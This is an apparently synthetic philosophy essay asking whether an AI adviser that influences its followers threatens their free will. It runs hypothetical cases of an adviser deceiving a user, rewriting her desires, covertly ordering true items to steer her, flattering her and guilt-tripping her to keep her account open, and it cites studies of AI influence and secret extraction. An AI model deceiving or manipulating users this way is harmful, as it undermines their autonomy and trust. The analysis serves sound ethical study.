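# Would an AI that influences its followers, or grants them powers, threaten their free will?

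## What free will and autonomy require

Philosophy of action and political philosophy both bear on whether an AI that influences its followers, or gives them powers, would threaten their free will. A follower here is a person who regularly takes guidance from an AI out of trust, habit, affection or belief in its authority. Philosophers disagree about what free will is. They also distinguish it from autonomy and from other freedoms that people confuse in everyday speech, and an influence can damage one of these without affecting the others.

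An invented example shows the different ways an AI might affect a person's choice. Noor, who consults an AI adviser every day, must choose between a job in Lisbon and staying near her frail father, whose care would otherwise fall to her sister. The adviser favours Lisbon, and the example has six versions. In the first, it argues for the move, setting out salaries, rents and the cost of home care so that she can check the figures. In the second, it misleads her by saying that her sister is happy to take over, when her sister has said nothing of the kind. In the third, it alters her desires directly, through a device that acts on her brain. In the fourth, she has come to love the adviser and goes partly to please it. In the fifth, it gives her an ability, because she speaks no Portuguese and can do the job only if the adviser interprets for her. This is a granted power, meaning an ability or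 resource that a person has only because an AI supplies it and that the AI or its owner may be able to withdraw. In the sixth, the adviser could do any of these things but does none of them.

### Four freedoms that can come apart

Free will is the control over her actions that Noor needs in order to be morally responsible for them, which roughly means deserving praise or blame. Many philosophers define the term this way, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) reports, though some deny that responsibility requires free will. Autonomy is governing one's life by values and reasons that are one's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes it from freedom of action, which is the ability to act on one's desires without constraint and perhaps with enough resources. Autonomy concerns where a person's desires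 come from and whether they are authentically hers. Noor's range of options is what her circumstances leave open to her. Freedom from domination, the basis of a political theory by Philip Pettit, means that nobody has the power to interfere in her choices at will, whether or not they use it.

Noor can lose any one of these and keep the others. Suppose the Lisbon firm cancels the post. She has one fewer option, but she still controls what she does and runs her life by her own judgment. Or suppose the company that owns the adviser could cut off her interpreter on a whim but never does. She weighs the job and could decide either way for her own reasons, yet she lives under the company's power.

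Free will can go missing for a single act. Noor decides to leave, on values she has held for years, and at the airport gate a panic that she cannot resist turns her back. She does not deserve blame for missing the flight. Nobody barred her way or had power over her, and she remains an autonomous person overall, much as an addicted smoker may govern the rest of her life while being helpless about cigarettes. (About this one act she is no more autonomous than she is free, so the case depends on taking autonomy as a trait of the whole person.)

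The reverse case is harder to construct. Suppose an earlier adviser, since switched off, drilled into Noor as a teenager the belief that career matters more than family, and trained her never to question it. She now leaves for Lisbon because of that belief. She still understands the case for staying, and would stay if her father had a stroke, so she seems to have enough control to be responsible for leaving. But the value she acts on is hardly her own. Some philosophers would reject this description because they tie responsibility more closely to autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* points out that several leading theorists of responsibility write as if a person who fails their test for responsibility does not really govern herself either.

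Autonomy also has a basic and an ideal form. Basic autonomy is the status of an adult who can speak and answer for herself, and any sensible account must grant it to most adults. Ideal autonomy is a life free of every distorting influence, which perhaps nobody has. It is far less serious for an AI to keep Noor from ideal autonomy than to take away her basic autonomy, and people who complain about AI influence often don't make clear which they mean.

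### The ability to do otherwise

According to the Principle of Alternative Possibilities, a person is responsible for an act only if she could have done something else. The familiar excuse "I had no choice" rests on this principle, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) lists "Someone made me do it" as a related excuse. If the principle is right, an AI takes away a person's free will when it leaves her no alternative.

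Determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future, seems to rule out alternatives for everyone. Incompatibilists hold that free will cannot exist in such a world. Their best-known argument is the Consequence Argument, which Carl Ginet first developed and Peter van Inwagen made famous. Its premises are that no one has power over the past or the laws, or over the fact that these together entail everything that happens later. Its conclusion is that no one has power over what happens later, including their own acts. Compatibilists hold that free will and determinism can both be real. Some dispute the argument, as David Lewis did when he replied that a person may be able to do something such that, had she done it, a law of nature would have been broken, without having the absurd ability to break laws by her own act. Others leave the argument unchallenged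 and deny that responsibility needs alternatives, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) explains.

Much of this dispute makes no difference to the question about AI. If determinism is true, it holds for Noor with or without an adviser. An incompatibilist who accepts determinism must conclude that she never had free will for the adviser to take. An incompatibilist who rejects it will ask whether the adviser's influence settles her choice or leaves it open. Compatibilists need a way to distinguish one influence from another whether or not determinism is true.

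Hobbes, Hume and later compatibilists said that a person could have done otherwise if she would have done otherwise had she chosen to. Suppose the adviser's device leaves Noor unable even to want to stay. If she chose to stay, she would, since nothing outside her would prevent it. By this test she is free, even though she cannot make that choice. Decades ago, critics refuted the analysis with a similar example, a man whose agoraphobia prevents him from choosing to go outside. More recent versions hold the person's inner make-up fixed when asking what she would do, but opponents such as Randolph Clarke reply that some phobics still count as able under these versions.

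Frankfurt (1969) gave a different argument against the principle. In his example, Jones has decided to shoot Smith. Black wants this too, and has secretly arranged to make Jones do it if he wavers. A teaching handout in MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* describes this arrangement as a device in Jones's brain. Jones never wavers, so the device never activates, and he shoots Smith for his own reasons. He could not have done otherwise, yet he seems fully to blame. If that is right, Noor is responsible for going even if her adviser would have blocked her from staying, as long as it never had to.

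David Widerker, Ginet and Robert Kane answered with a dilemma. Black needs some advance sign of what Jones will decide. If the sign guarantees the decision, the example assumes that Jones's decision is determined, and an incompatibilist will not agree that he is responsible. If it doesn't, Jones can still decide the other way after giving it. Defenders have since designed cases meant to avoid both problems, and the dispute is unresolved. But the example led many compatibilists to look for control in how an action actually comes about.

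### Desires about desires

In 1971, Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from second-order desires, which are desires about those desires. A second-order volition is the desire that a particular first-order desire move you to act. Frankfurt gives the example of a therapist who wants to feel a craving for narcotics in order to understand a patient, but has no wish to act on it. The therapist has a second-order desire but no second-order volition in favour of the drug.

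Frankfurt then compares two addicts with irresistible cravings. The unwilling addict wants to act on a different desire but takes the drug anyway. The willing addict is glad of her craving. Frankfurt concludes that the willing addict takes the drug of her own free will and the unwilling one does not. On this view, a person acts freely when she acts on the desire she wants to act on.

Some kinds of attachment are easy to classify under this theory. Suppose Noor longs for the adviser's approval and goes to Lisbon to win it. She acts freely if she is content to be moved by this longing, but if she wishes it didn't move her, she is like the unwilling addict.

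Gary Watson objected that a person can feel as estranged from a second-order desire as from a first-order one, so that ever higher levels seem to need endorsement too. The problem that matters most for AI is that a device that gave Noor the desire to leave could also give her the wish to have that desire. The two levels would then match, and on the theory as philosophers usually state it, she would be free. One remark of Frankfurt's, highlighted in notes on the paper at Pomona College, suggests otherwise. He says a person may feel a lack of freedom on realising that the match is "not his own doing but only a happy chance." An engineered match is not Noor's own doing either, but the remark concerns what she would notice, and a thorough enough device would keep her from noticing anything.

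### Responding to reasons

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza (1998) looked instead at what the process behind an action would do if the reasons were different. They call the way an action comes about its mechanism; ordinary deliberation is one, and a phobia is another. The mechanism must be receptive to reasons, which requires that the person can recognise reasons, including moral ones, and understand what they imply. It must also be reactive to reasons, but only weakly. There must be at least one possible situation, under the same laws of nature, in which the same mechanism operates, the person has sufficient reason to do otherwise, and she does otherwise for that reason.

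This account works for Jones. To test him, we hold fixed the deliberation that actually produced the shooting, set Black aside, and vary the reasons. If Jones had learned of a decisive reason not to kill, the same deliberation might have led him to put the gun down. So he has what Fischer calls guidance control over what he does, even though he lacks regulative control, the power to bring about one outcome or the other. The agoraphobic fails the test because no reason to go out would move him while the phobia operates.

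We can apply the same test to Noor by keeping the process that sends her to Lisbon and imagining that her father has a stroke. If she has been arguing with the adviser, she will presumably reconsider. If a device has fixed her desire to leave so firmly that no news could change it, she will go anyway, and on this account she is not responsible. Someone acting out of love may or may not be responsible, since devoted people often change course for good reasons but sometimes cannot.

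Deception, more surprisingly, leaves Noor's reasons-responsiveness intact. When misled, she deliberates well from a false belief about her sister, and would have stayed had she known the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) makes a related point about Othello, who kills Desdemona on false suspicions and is still the author of the deed. Noor may well escape blame, but her excuse is reasonable ignorance rather than lack of control. On this account of free will, the adviser has wronged her without impairing hers.

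A stronger manipulator could give Noor new values and a mechanism that responds to reasons in light of them, and she would still satisfy the account. Fischer and Ravizza therefore add that the person must have taken responsibility for the mechanism. She must see herself as an agent when she acts from it and as a fair target of praise and blame, and she must hold these beliefs on appropriate evidence. Critics reply that a manipulator could arrange that too. Derk Pereboom and Alfred Mele have turned such cases into an argument against compatibilism in general.

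### How a desire came about

Historical accounts, such as those of John Christman (1991) and Mele (1993), offer the obvious fix by making Noor's present autonomy depend partly on how she came to be as she is. Two people with the same values and powers of reflection may differ in autonomy because one developed her values gradually and the other received them from a machine overnight.

For Christman and Mele, whether a history is a good one depends largely on whether it leaves a person able to assess her motives against everything else she believes and wants, and to adjust them accordingly. Her conclusions may be mistaken, but an upbringing that removed her ability to question her own attitudes would in effect leave her governed by whoever designed it. This explains what is wrong in the case of the teenage Noor, whose training worked by preventing a question from ever arising.

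Historical accounts risk being circular. They depend on identifying which processes distort a person's reflection, which is hard to do without already relying on an idea of which processes leave her self-governing. They also leave some room for luck. She did not choose the values with which she began to reflect, so even a good history cannot be entirely her own making.

### Why influence alone cannot be the threat

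It follows that Noor's choice can still be her own even though the adviser shaped it. Her parents, teachers, friends and the language she thinks in shaped it too, and if outside influence were enough to destroy autonomy, nobody would have any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* surveys writers on relational autonomy, who go further and treat persons as socially and historically embedded from the start. Influence can even help make self-government possible. Christman (2025), in *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, cites Joel Anderson's idea of social "scaffolding", which extends beyond personal relationships to buildings and technology that enable people to live autonomously. An adviser that reminds Noor of her own long-term plans when she is tired might be part of that scaffolding.

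The accounts above suggest two ways that some influences differ from those of a decent upbringing. Good parents press their values on a child, often before she can argue back, but they usually leave her able to question those values later and act on her conclusions. They also leave her with trust in her own judgement, which relational theorists regard as a condition of having a point of view at all. An adviser could weaken that ability or that trust without telling her anything false.

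A follower who reflects carefully and then decides to do whatever the AI recommends is a less clear case. Under procedural theories, her autonomy depends only on how she reached that decision, so she may count as autonomous. Under substantive theories, such as Marina Oshana's, a person living under another's command is not autonomous, however freely she entered the arrangement. Substantive theories therefore seem to disqualify ways of life, including strict religious ones, that some people knowingly choose. The objection to procedural theories is that they can count people as autonomous even when oppressive conditions have led them to want less.

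Philosophers sort influence into three broad kinds. Rational persuasion changes someone's mind by giving evidence and arguments that she can inspect and reject. Manipulation works by trickery, hidden means or pressure, and is neither rational persuasion nor coercion, though philosophers dispute its exact definition. Coercion gets someone to act by threatening to make her worse off than some baseline if she refuses.

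In the free-will literature, "manipulation" can also mean the wholesale reprogramming of a mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) calls this global manipulation, to distinguish it from ordinary manipulation such as guilt trips and flattery. It notes that few philosophers have asked whether the ordinary kind does on a small scale what the global kind does completely. The entry also quotes Joseph Raz, who argues that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions." If Raz is right, manipulation and coercion interfere with different freedoms. The table extends this idea to Noor's adviser, but its pairings are a hypothesis that hard cases and experiments may overturn.

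| What the adviser does | Freedom most at risk | Reason for the guess |
|---|---|---|
| Argues with Noor | None | She can check the arguments and reject them |
| Misleads or pressures her | Autonomy | Her deliberation still works, but on terms someone else has rigged |
| Alters her desires directly | Free will and autonomy | Her conduct may stop responding to reasons, and the new desires bypass her reflection |
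| Judges in her place, at her wish | Autonomy | She may lose the habit or the ability of judging for herself |
| Becomes someone she loves | Autonomy, and free will in extreme cases | Devotion may outweigh any reason to refuse |
| Threatens her | Range of options | Refusing now costs more than it did |
| Grants her a power | Freedom from domination | Her options grow, but someone else can take them back |
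| Could do any of these, and does not | Freedom from domination | Her choices depend on another's restraint |

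## An AI that controls or predicts the mind itself

A device that rewrote Noor's desires would be a case of global manipulation. In philosophers' examples the manipulator is usually a god, a team of neuroscientists or a regime of brainwashing, but it could also be an AI. The usual intuition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the victim loses free will. This intuition is harder to justify than it seems, because a skilful manipulator could leave intact every ability that compatibilists think free will consists in. Incompatibilists use this difficulty to argue against compatibilism, and the replies to their argument imply different answers about whether Noor would still have free will.

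### Pereboom's four cases

Derk Pereboom published the best-known version of the argument in 1995 and has revised it several times. It consists of four stories in which Professor Plum decides to kill Ms White for his own advantage. According to an outline by the IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies), Plum's decision in each story comes from a process that meets the conditions compatibilists have proposed. He acts in character, since he is often but not always selfish. He wants to be moved by the desire that moves him. He would have spared White if the reasons had been different enough, and he understands moral reasons and sometimes acts on them. Earlier causes also leave only one possible outcome in each story.

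In Case 1, neuroscientists use something like radio to control Plum's brain. In the older version, they created him and produce each of his mental states moment by moment. In the 2014 version, they press a button just before he begins to reason. This makes his thinking more selfish than it would have been, and the decision to kill follows.

In Case 2, the neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, knowing that this would one day lead him to kill White. They do not intervene once he is an adult.

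In Case 3, which has no neuroscientists, Plum's family and community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to resist or change the training.

In Case 4, Plum had an ordinary upbringing in a deterministic universe. Nobody planned anything, but the distant past and the laws of nature together guarantee that he will kill White.

Most readers excuse Plum in Case 1. Pereboom then asks what could make him responsible in a later case. Case 2 differs from Case 1 mainly in timing, and it would be odd if programming excused someone when it happened a minute before the murder but not when it happened thirty years before. Case 3 replaces the programming with schooling, which fixes Plum's character just as firmly. Case 4 removes the people who shaped him, but this gives him no more control over his decision. Pereboom concludes that Plum is not responsible in any of the four cases, and that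 the best explanation in each is that causes beyond his control settle what he decides.

Pereboom's concern is that determinism also seems to stop people from being the ultimate sources of what they do. His argument does not depend on whether Plum could have done otherwise, so it applies even to compatibilists who followed Frankfurt in denying that moral responsibility requires alternative possibilities.

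### The zygote argument

Alfred Mele's version uses a single story. Diana, a goddess in a deterministic universe, wants a certain event to occur in thirty years. From her knowledge of the laws of nature and the complete state of the world, she works out that a particular zygote, placed in a woman called Mary, will grow into a man whose action brings the event about. She assembles the zygote atom by atom. The man, Ernie, grows up with excellent self-control. Thirty years later he deliberates rationally, judges that the act is best and performs it. Diana never interferes with him after creating the zygote.

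Pereboom's and Mele's arguments share a structure:

1. A person who acts as a result of this kind of manipulation does not act freely and is not morally responsible, even if they meet every condition that compatibilists propose.
2. Nothing that matters to freedom or responsibility separates that person from someone who meets the same conditions in an ordinary deterministic world.
3. So nobody in a deterministic world acts freely or is morally responsible.

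Pereboom supports the second premise in small steps, while Mele relies on a single comparison between Ernie's zygote and any other. Mele takes no side on whether compatibilism is true.

Even if both premises are true, they may prove less than incompatibilists want. Mickelson (2020), in *The Zygote Argument Is Still Invalid*, points out that they show only that nobody has free will in a deterministic universe. Mele's original conclusion was that determinism takes free will away. But perhaps nobody is free in any universe, deterministic or not, for instance because nobody can create their own character from nothing.

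The first premise rests largely on intuition, and people's intuitions about Ernie are weaker than those about Plum in Case 1. Cova argues in *It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start* that ordinary people's judgments about zygote cases do not support the argument. In *Zygote Argument Remixed*, John Martin Fischer replaces the goddess with an ordinary couple, John and Mary, who conceive a child with specific plans for what he will do. Fischer thinks these plans don't affect whether the grown man is responsible thirty years later. Stephen Kearns examines four readings of Mele's argument in *Aborting the zygote argument* (2012) and rejects them all.

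### Accepting that the manipulated person is free

Michael McKenna denies the first premise, a reply he calls the hard line. *Resisting the manipulation argument* (McKenna 2014) concedes that this means resisting an attractive intuition. McKenna reads Pereboom's cases in reverse, starting with Case 4. Compatibilists and incompatibilists disagree about whether Plum is responsible in that case, so nobody is entitled to assume at the start that he isn't. If Pereboom is right that no step between the cases makes a difference, anyone with an open mind about Case 4 should also have one about Case 1. McKenna also asks readers to look at Plum from the inside, as a man who weighs considerations and acts on his conclusions, much as anyone does.

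Critics have replied with a case in which a scientist first takes over only Plum's arm and makes it fire the gun. Plum is clearly not to blame for that. A hard-liner has to explain why Plum becomes responsible once the scientist also controls the desires that move the arm. The best available answer is that a hijacked arm does not respond to Plum's reasons at all, whereas the implanted desires work through his reasoning. That difference is real, but many people will feel that controlling Plum's desires takes more from him than controlling his arm.

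Suppose the AI rewrites Noor's values overnight so that she cares far more about her career than about her father, and the next morning she reflects on the change and wholeheartedly approves. On the hard line, she still goes to Lisbon of her own free will, as long as her new outlook responds to reasons. The AI has wronged her by changing her without permission, and a hard-liner can blame it or its makers for that. But the hard line also implies that an AI could do the same to all its followers without reducing the amount of free will in the world. Because Noor had a different character before the change, the hard line is harder to accept in her case than in the case of Ernie, who never had another character.

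### Finding a missing condition

Other compatibilists deny the second premise. According to Pereboom's *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, defenders of this soft-line reply hold that the agent is responsible in some of the cases but not in others, because the others fail a condition that a compatibilist can plausibly require.

The older form of Case 1 is the easiest to challenge. If neuroscientists produce Plum's every state from moment to moment, he resembles a puppet, and it is doubtful that he is reasoning or acting at all. Demetriou's *The Soft-line Solution* takes the soft line and argues that McKenna's reply misses many plausible readings of the case. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (*Ergo*, 2025) also confines its soft-line reply to Case 1 and, as its title indicates, holds that the manipulation damages Plum's capacity to act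 intentionally.

Pereboom tries to meet this objection with the single button in the 2014 version. He observes that a stubbed toe or a defeat for one's favourite team can also make a person more selfish for a while, and nobody thinks this stops them from being an agent. The comparison supports the claim that Plum is still an agent, but it also makes it less obvious that people should excuse him because of the button, since they do not usually excuse a murder because the murderer had stubbed his toe.

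Fischer requires that a person own the mechanism that produces the act, which he explains as taking responsibility for that mechanism. Pereboom answers that Plum owns his mechanism as much in Case 1 as in Case 2, so this condition cannot distinguish the cases. If he is right, Fischer must either excuse Plum in both cases or hold him responsible in both. Pereboom thinks this leads Fischer towards the second option, known as the hard line.

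The soft line is most useful for separating two things an AI might do to Noor. If it generated her thoughts continuously, going to Lisbon would hardly be her act, and she would lose her agency as well as her free will. If it changed her values once and then left her alone, she would soon be an agent again. A compatibilist who denies that she goes freely in that second case needs a condition for free will that concerns more than how her mind works now.

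### Why her past might matter

Mele describes two killers whose cases suggest such a condition. Chuck deliberately made himself cruel over many years. Sally was unusually kind until manipulators gave her values like Chuck's overnight. When each of them kills someone, they may be equally able to recognise reasons and deliberate, yet many people judge that Chuck is responsible and Sally is not. They differ in how they acquired their values.

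The rewritten Noor resembles Sally. Noor had spent years building a life around her family, and the AI removed the commitments she would have used to judge the change. Her approval the next morning does not make up for this loss, because the same edit produced both the approval and her new values. On a historical view, she is neither autonomous nor responsible when she boards the plane that day, although she might become both. If the AI leaves her new values open to revision, and she lives with them for some years, tests them against experience and keeps them, they begin to look like anyone else's values.

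The same view can explain why some edits would be harmless. Suppose that, after months of thought, Noor asked the AI to remove the panic that made her turn back at the airport. The device would still alter her brain and change what she wants, but she would have asked for this because of values she already had, and it would leave her better able to act on her reasons. So directly changing a desire does not by itself destroy free will.

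Historical accounts have more trouble with people who are designed from the beginning. Neither Ernie nor the Plum of Case 2 had earlier values that someone could override. Some philosophers hold that a person is responsible unless their history contains something like Sally's night, and Ernie passes this negative condition. Others favour a positive condition, which requires the person to have had some part in forming their own character. Whether Ernie meets it depends on how large a part is enough. A compatibilist can also excuse Ernie by pointing to Diana's intention, since she arranged his whole life so that he would perform this act, and no one does that to ordinary people.

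Someone's freedom more plausibly depends on what an AI does to her than on whether it meant to do it. Pereboom imagines a machine that forms by chance and manipulates people exactly as the neuroscientists did, and Plum seems no more responsible when the machine manipulates him. Likewise, an AI trained to keep Noor's attention might rewrite her values as an unintended side effect. It would be strange if she were unfree only when the AI meant to change her, since her brain and values would be the same either way. Intention plausibly matters to how much blame the AI's makers deserve.

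We can assess Noor's case without settling the dispute about determinism, because replacing an adult's values overnight differs from ordinary causation in ways that have nothing to do with determinism. On most of these theories, this destroys her autonomy, at least for a time. Whether it also destroys her free will depends on whether the hard line is right.

### A monitor that never steps in

The AI might also leave Noor's desires alone and act like Black in Frankfurt's example. It would monitor her brain activity and force her to go to Lisbon only if she were about to decide to stay. On Frankfurt's view, if the AI never has to step in, she is responsible for going even though she had no alternative.

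Some critics reply that Noor did have an alternative. She could at least have begun to decide to stay, which would have set off the monitor. Fischer called this a "flicker of freedom" and argued that it is too slight to matter, since a person could not be responsible for an involuntary twitch that triggers a device. Other critics argue that Noor is responsible only for going *on her own*. She could have avoided that, because if the AI had stepped in, she would have gone because it forced her to, so the Principle of Alternative Possibilities still holds.

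Widerker, Ginet and Kane pressed a dilemma against Frankfurt about the sign that Black relies on, and it applies especially to a machine that works by detecting patterns. Pereboom designed an example to escape this dilemma, and with small changes it fits Noor. Suppose that she could decide to stay only if she first thought hard about her father's situation, but that doing so would not guarantee that she stayed. The monitor watches for this kind of thinking and would intervene as soon as it began. Noor never thinks about him in that way, and goes. The sign does not determine her decision, so the example does not assume determinism, yet she could not have decided to stay. On Pereboom's view, she is blameworthy. Widerker replies that she could have thought harder about her father, and that we blame her precisely for not doing so.

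Frankfurt's Black never makes a mistake, but a real monitor would. Take 1,000 followers facing Noor's choice, 100 of whom would decide to stay. Suppose the monitor correctly flags 90% of those 100 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 900. It would then override 180 people, 90 of whom would have gone to Lisbon anyway. It would replace those 90 people's free decisions with forced ones without changing what they do, and it would miss 10 people who decide to stay. Frankfurt's example applies only to the followers the monitor leaves alone. If he is right, their decisions remain their own. It is a separate complaint that they live under a power that could have overruled them.

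### Why prediction does not force a choice

A monitor of this kind has to predict as well as intervene, and people often find the prediction itself disturbing. If the AI knew last week that Noor would go, her deliberation this week can seem like a formality.

Theologians have argued for some fifteen centuries about whether people can act freely if God knows what they will do. The crudest argument that they can't makes a logical mistake. It is necessarily true that if God knows Noor will go, she will go, since nobody can know a falsehood. But it doesn't follow that she will go necessarily. Medieval logicians called the first the necessity of the consequence and the second the necessity of the consequent. Similarly, if someone sees Noor sitting, she must be sitting, but she can still stand up.

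Nelson Pike gave a stronger form of the argument in 1965. Suppose that yesterday God believed Noor would go. God cannot be mistaken, and nobody can now change what God believed yesterday, so nobody, including Noor, can now bring it about that she stays. Boethius had answered an earlier version in the sixth century by placing God outside time, so that God's knowledge is not a fact about yesterday. William of Ockham held that some facts that appear to concern the past, such as a true belief about what Noor will do, are partly about the future and so need not be beyond her control.

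The argument does not apply to an AI, because an AI can be mistaken. If Noor stayed, the forecast would be false, and no one would have had to change the past. Even a perfect record would show only that the AI had not been wrong so far. Noor's sister, knowing what Noor cares about, may also be sure that Noor will go, and be right. An accurate forecast of this kind is a sign that Noor acts in character and for steady reasons, which most compatibilists count in favour of her freedom. Even if determinism made perfect forecasts possible, any threat to her free will would come from determinism, not from the forecast.

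### How prediction becomes control

The sixteenth-century Jesuit Luis de Molina held that God also knew, before creating anything, what every possible person would freely do in every possible situation. God could therefore get the actions he wanted by choosing which situations to create, without forcing anyone. Molina believed that this left human beings free. To steer people in the same way, a predictor needs forecasts of what they would do under different conditions and the power to choose those conditions.

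An AI that selects what Noor reads has some of that power. It might open her morning briefing with either of two true items, one about salaries in Lisbon and the other about the difficulty of finding good home care. It estimates a 70% chance that she will go if she reads about salaries first and a 40% chance if she reads about care first. By its estimate, then, it can change the probability that she goes by 30 percentage points through its choice of opening item. In general, if *p(x)* is the probability that she goes after seeing *x*, the AI's influence over this choice is the gap between the highest and lowest values of *p(x)* among the things it can show her.

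An AI can therefore be good at predicting choices without having much control over them, or the reverse. If Noor is 99% likely to go whatever she reads, the AI can forecast her choice almost perfectly but has almost no control over it. An AI can also have considerable control over a population while predicting individuals badly. If a change of wording shifts each of a million followers' chance of making a particular choice by only two percentage points, it alters about 20,000 decisions, although nobody could say confidently whose. An AI can also use control to improve its predictions. If its trainers reward accurate forecasts, it can raise its score by showing people things that make them more predictable.

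A definition from Anna Gausen, a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, makes the same distinction. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) proposes that an AI influences someone when it convinces them to do, believe or feel something they otherwise would not have. Under this definition, a forecast the AI keeps to itself is not influence, and neither is a monitor that never acts. Choosing Noor's briefing is influence if it changes her decision.

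The AI's influence does not necessarily remove Noor's free will. She still reads true information, weighs it and would change her mind if the reasons changed, so on Fischer and Ravizza's account she has the control that responsibility requires. Her autonomy is more at risk. If the order of two true items can shift her by 30 points, she is responding heavily to something other than their content, and the AI chose it for her. Telling her the forecast and how the AI chose the items would give her back some control, since she could then read the briefing in another order or decide to prove the forecast wrong.

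### How well AI systems read people

People read one another poorly, so the human standard for comparison with an AI is low. People correctly tell truth from lies about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, according to 2006 research cited in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), a comparison of language models as lie detectors.

*What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reviews two years of the AI Security Institute's own research on the subject, comprising dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants. Some experiments tested whether AI systems could discover what people were trying to hide. Gausen described social deduction games in which 16,000 people had an incentive to keep information from their conversation partner if that partner was an AI. She called the AI systems "superhuman" at extracting the secrets.

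This is evidence of considerable ability, but only part of it is prediction. An AI in such a game can also influence the player to reveal the secret by asking questions, building trust or passing for a human. A follower who confides in an AI every day makes the task much easier, since she has no incentive to hide anything.

Knowing what is in someone's mind is also different from knowing what they will do. *DialToM* (2026), a benchmark published in April, tests the two separately on conversations from counselling and persuasion. In one task, a model reads a dialogue and infers a speaker's mental state, including their beliefs, desires, intentions and trust in the other person. In the other, it receives only a description of the mental state and must pick how the conversation would continue. Models from several families did well at inferring mental states and much worse at using them to forecast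 behaviour. A study by Gu and colleagues had found a similar gap earlier that year.

The forecasting task deliberately gives models little information. A personal adviser would have the follower's whole history as well as a summary of her state of mind, and models have improved quickly since April. On the other hand, the next turn of a conversation should be easier to predict than whether someone will leave her father and move abroad, which may depend on an unexpected phone call. For now, the results suggest that AI systems are better at finding out what people think than at using that to predict what they will do. An AI can still steer people without understanding what they believe or want. It can try different briefings on many followers, record which ones lead to which choices, and use the most effective.

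## Where persuasion becomes manipulation

An AI can test briefings on its followers and keep the ones that work without lying to anyone or directly interfering with anyone's brain. Some of those briefings will persuade rationally, while others will resemble the guilt trips, flattery and nagging that people ordinarily call manipulation. Philosophers agree about many examples of manipulation, but no definition fits them all, and how much everyday AI behaviour counts as manipulation depends on the definition used.

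Four cases involving Noor and her adviser show where the definitions diverge. In the first, the adviser sends her forty items about Lisbon in a week. All are true and favour going, and she assumes they are a fair sample. In the second, it has learned that she likes to think of herself as the brave one in the family, so it keeps telling her, with some exaggeration, that few people would have the courage to move. In the third, she tries to close her account, and it replies that after two years together it will have nobody once she is gone. In the last, it fills in her new employer's forms. Because it judges she saves too little, it leaves a box ticked that puts a tenth of her salary into a pension. She can untick the box, and the pension would be good for her.

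### Bypassing reason

Manipulation can work through a person's reasoning. Someone who gives in to a guilt trip has deliberated, and her guilt was one of the things she weighed. Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reasoning would distinguish it from rational persuasion but exclude cases like this. The definition best fits subliminal advertising as films portray it, where a message too brief to notice makes people buy a drink without thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such techniques almost certainly don't work this well, and that a definition modelled on them would leave out nearly everything people call manipulation. Of the four cases, only the pension box could fit this definition, and only if Noor never thinks about it.

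A looser version counts any non-rational influence as manipulation. It covers the flattery and the plea, but also a photograph of a smoker's lungs, a request to imagine yourself in someone else's place, and a smart suit at a job interview. Few people would call the last three manipulative. We could count emotions that suit the situation as rational, but then we would have to decide which emotional appeals are suitable, and we needed the definition to decide that.

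### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. An influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and could not easily discover it by asking herself what was affecting her. In one of the paper's examples, a psychiatrist's advertisement appears only to people suspected of having depression, at the hours when they probably feel worst. The advertisement could be entirely accurate. The definition also explains why people feel played when they learn they were manipulated, but not when they are openly threatened.

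Research on AI still uses this idea. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tests an interface for exposing manipulative tactics, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective the user cannot see.

But some manipulation is open. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, borrows an example from Anne Barnhill in which Janice has booked a trip to New York and her father keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels guilty and cancels. In a harsher example from Moti Gorin, Adams and Wilson are competing for a promotion, and Wilson is a recovering alcoholic. Without hiding his aim, Adams drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and praises drunkenness until she relapses and loses the job.

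Susser and colleagues suspect that open guilt trips are usually covert ones that failed, because a person who notices an influence can take it into account when she decides. This reasoning is plausible for the flattery, which would probably lose much of its force once Noor saw the pattern. It is less plausible for Wilson, who knows exactly what Adams is doing and drinks anyway, because noticing an influence does not always enable a person to resist it.

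Klenk acknowledges a problem with no longer requiring manipulation to be covert. If Noor sees what the adviser is doing and willingly goes along, it is hard to say what is wrong. If she goes along unwillingly, the case starts to look like coercion. The plea seems to fall between these two cases, since the adviser does not threaten her, yet she would rather not be moved by it.

### Trickery and pressure

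Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulating someone means trying to make her beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it is on something less important to her choice. Shakespeare's Iago, who leads Othello into false beliefs and baseless jealousy, is the model case.

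This account handles the forty true facts well. Noor ends up with a false idea of how the considerations balance, and thinks about rents when she should be thinking about her father. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives a smaller example, in which someone who wants to keep you off a plane tells you truthfully about recent crashes.

However, every argument involves selecting facts, and *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) cites selective use of facts as a case where there may be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion. Noor's beliefs about the selection seem to matter most. If the adviser had presented the items as the case for Lisbon, she would have known to look for the other side.

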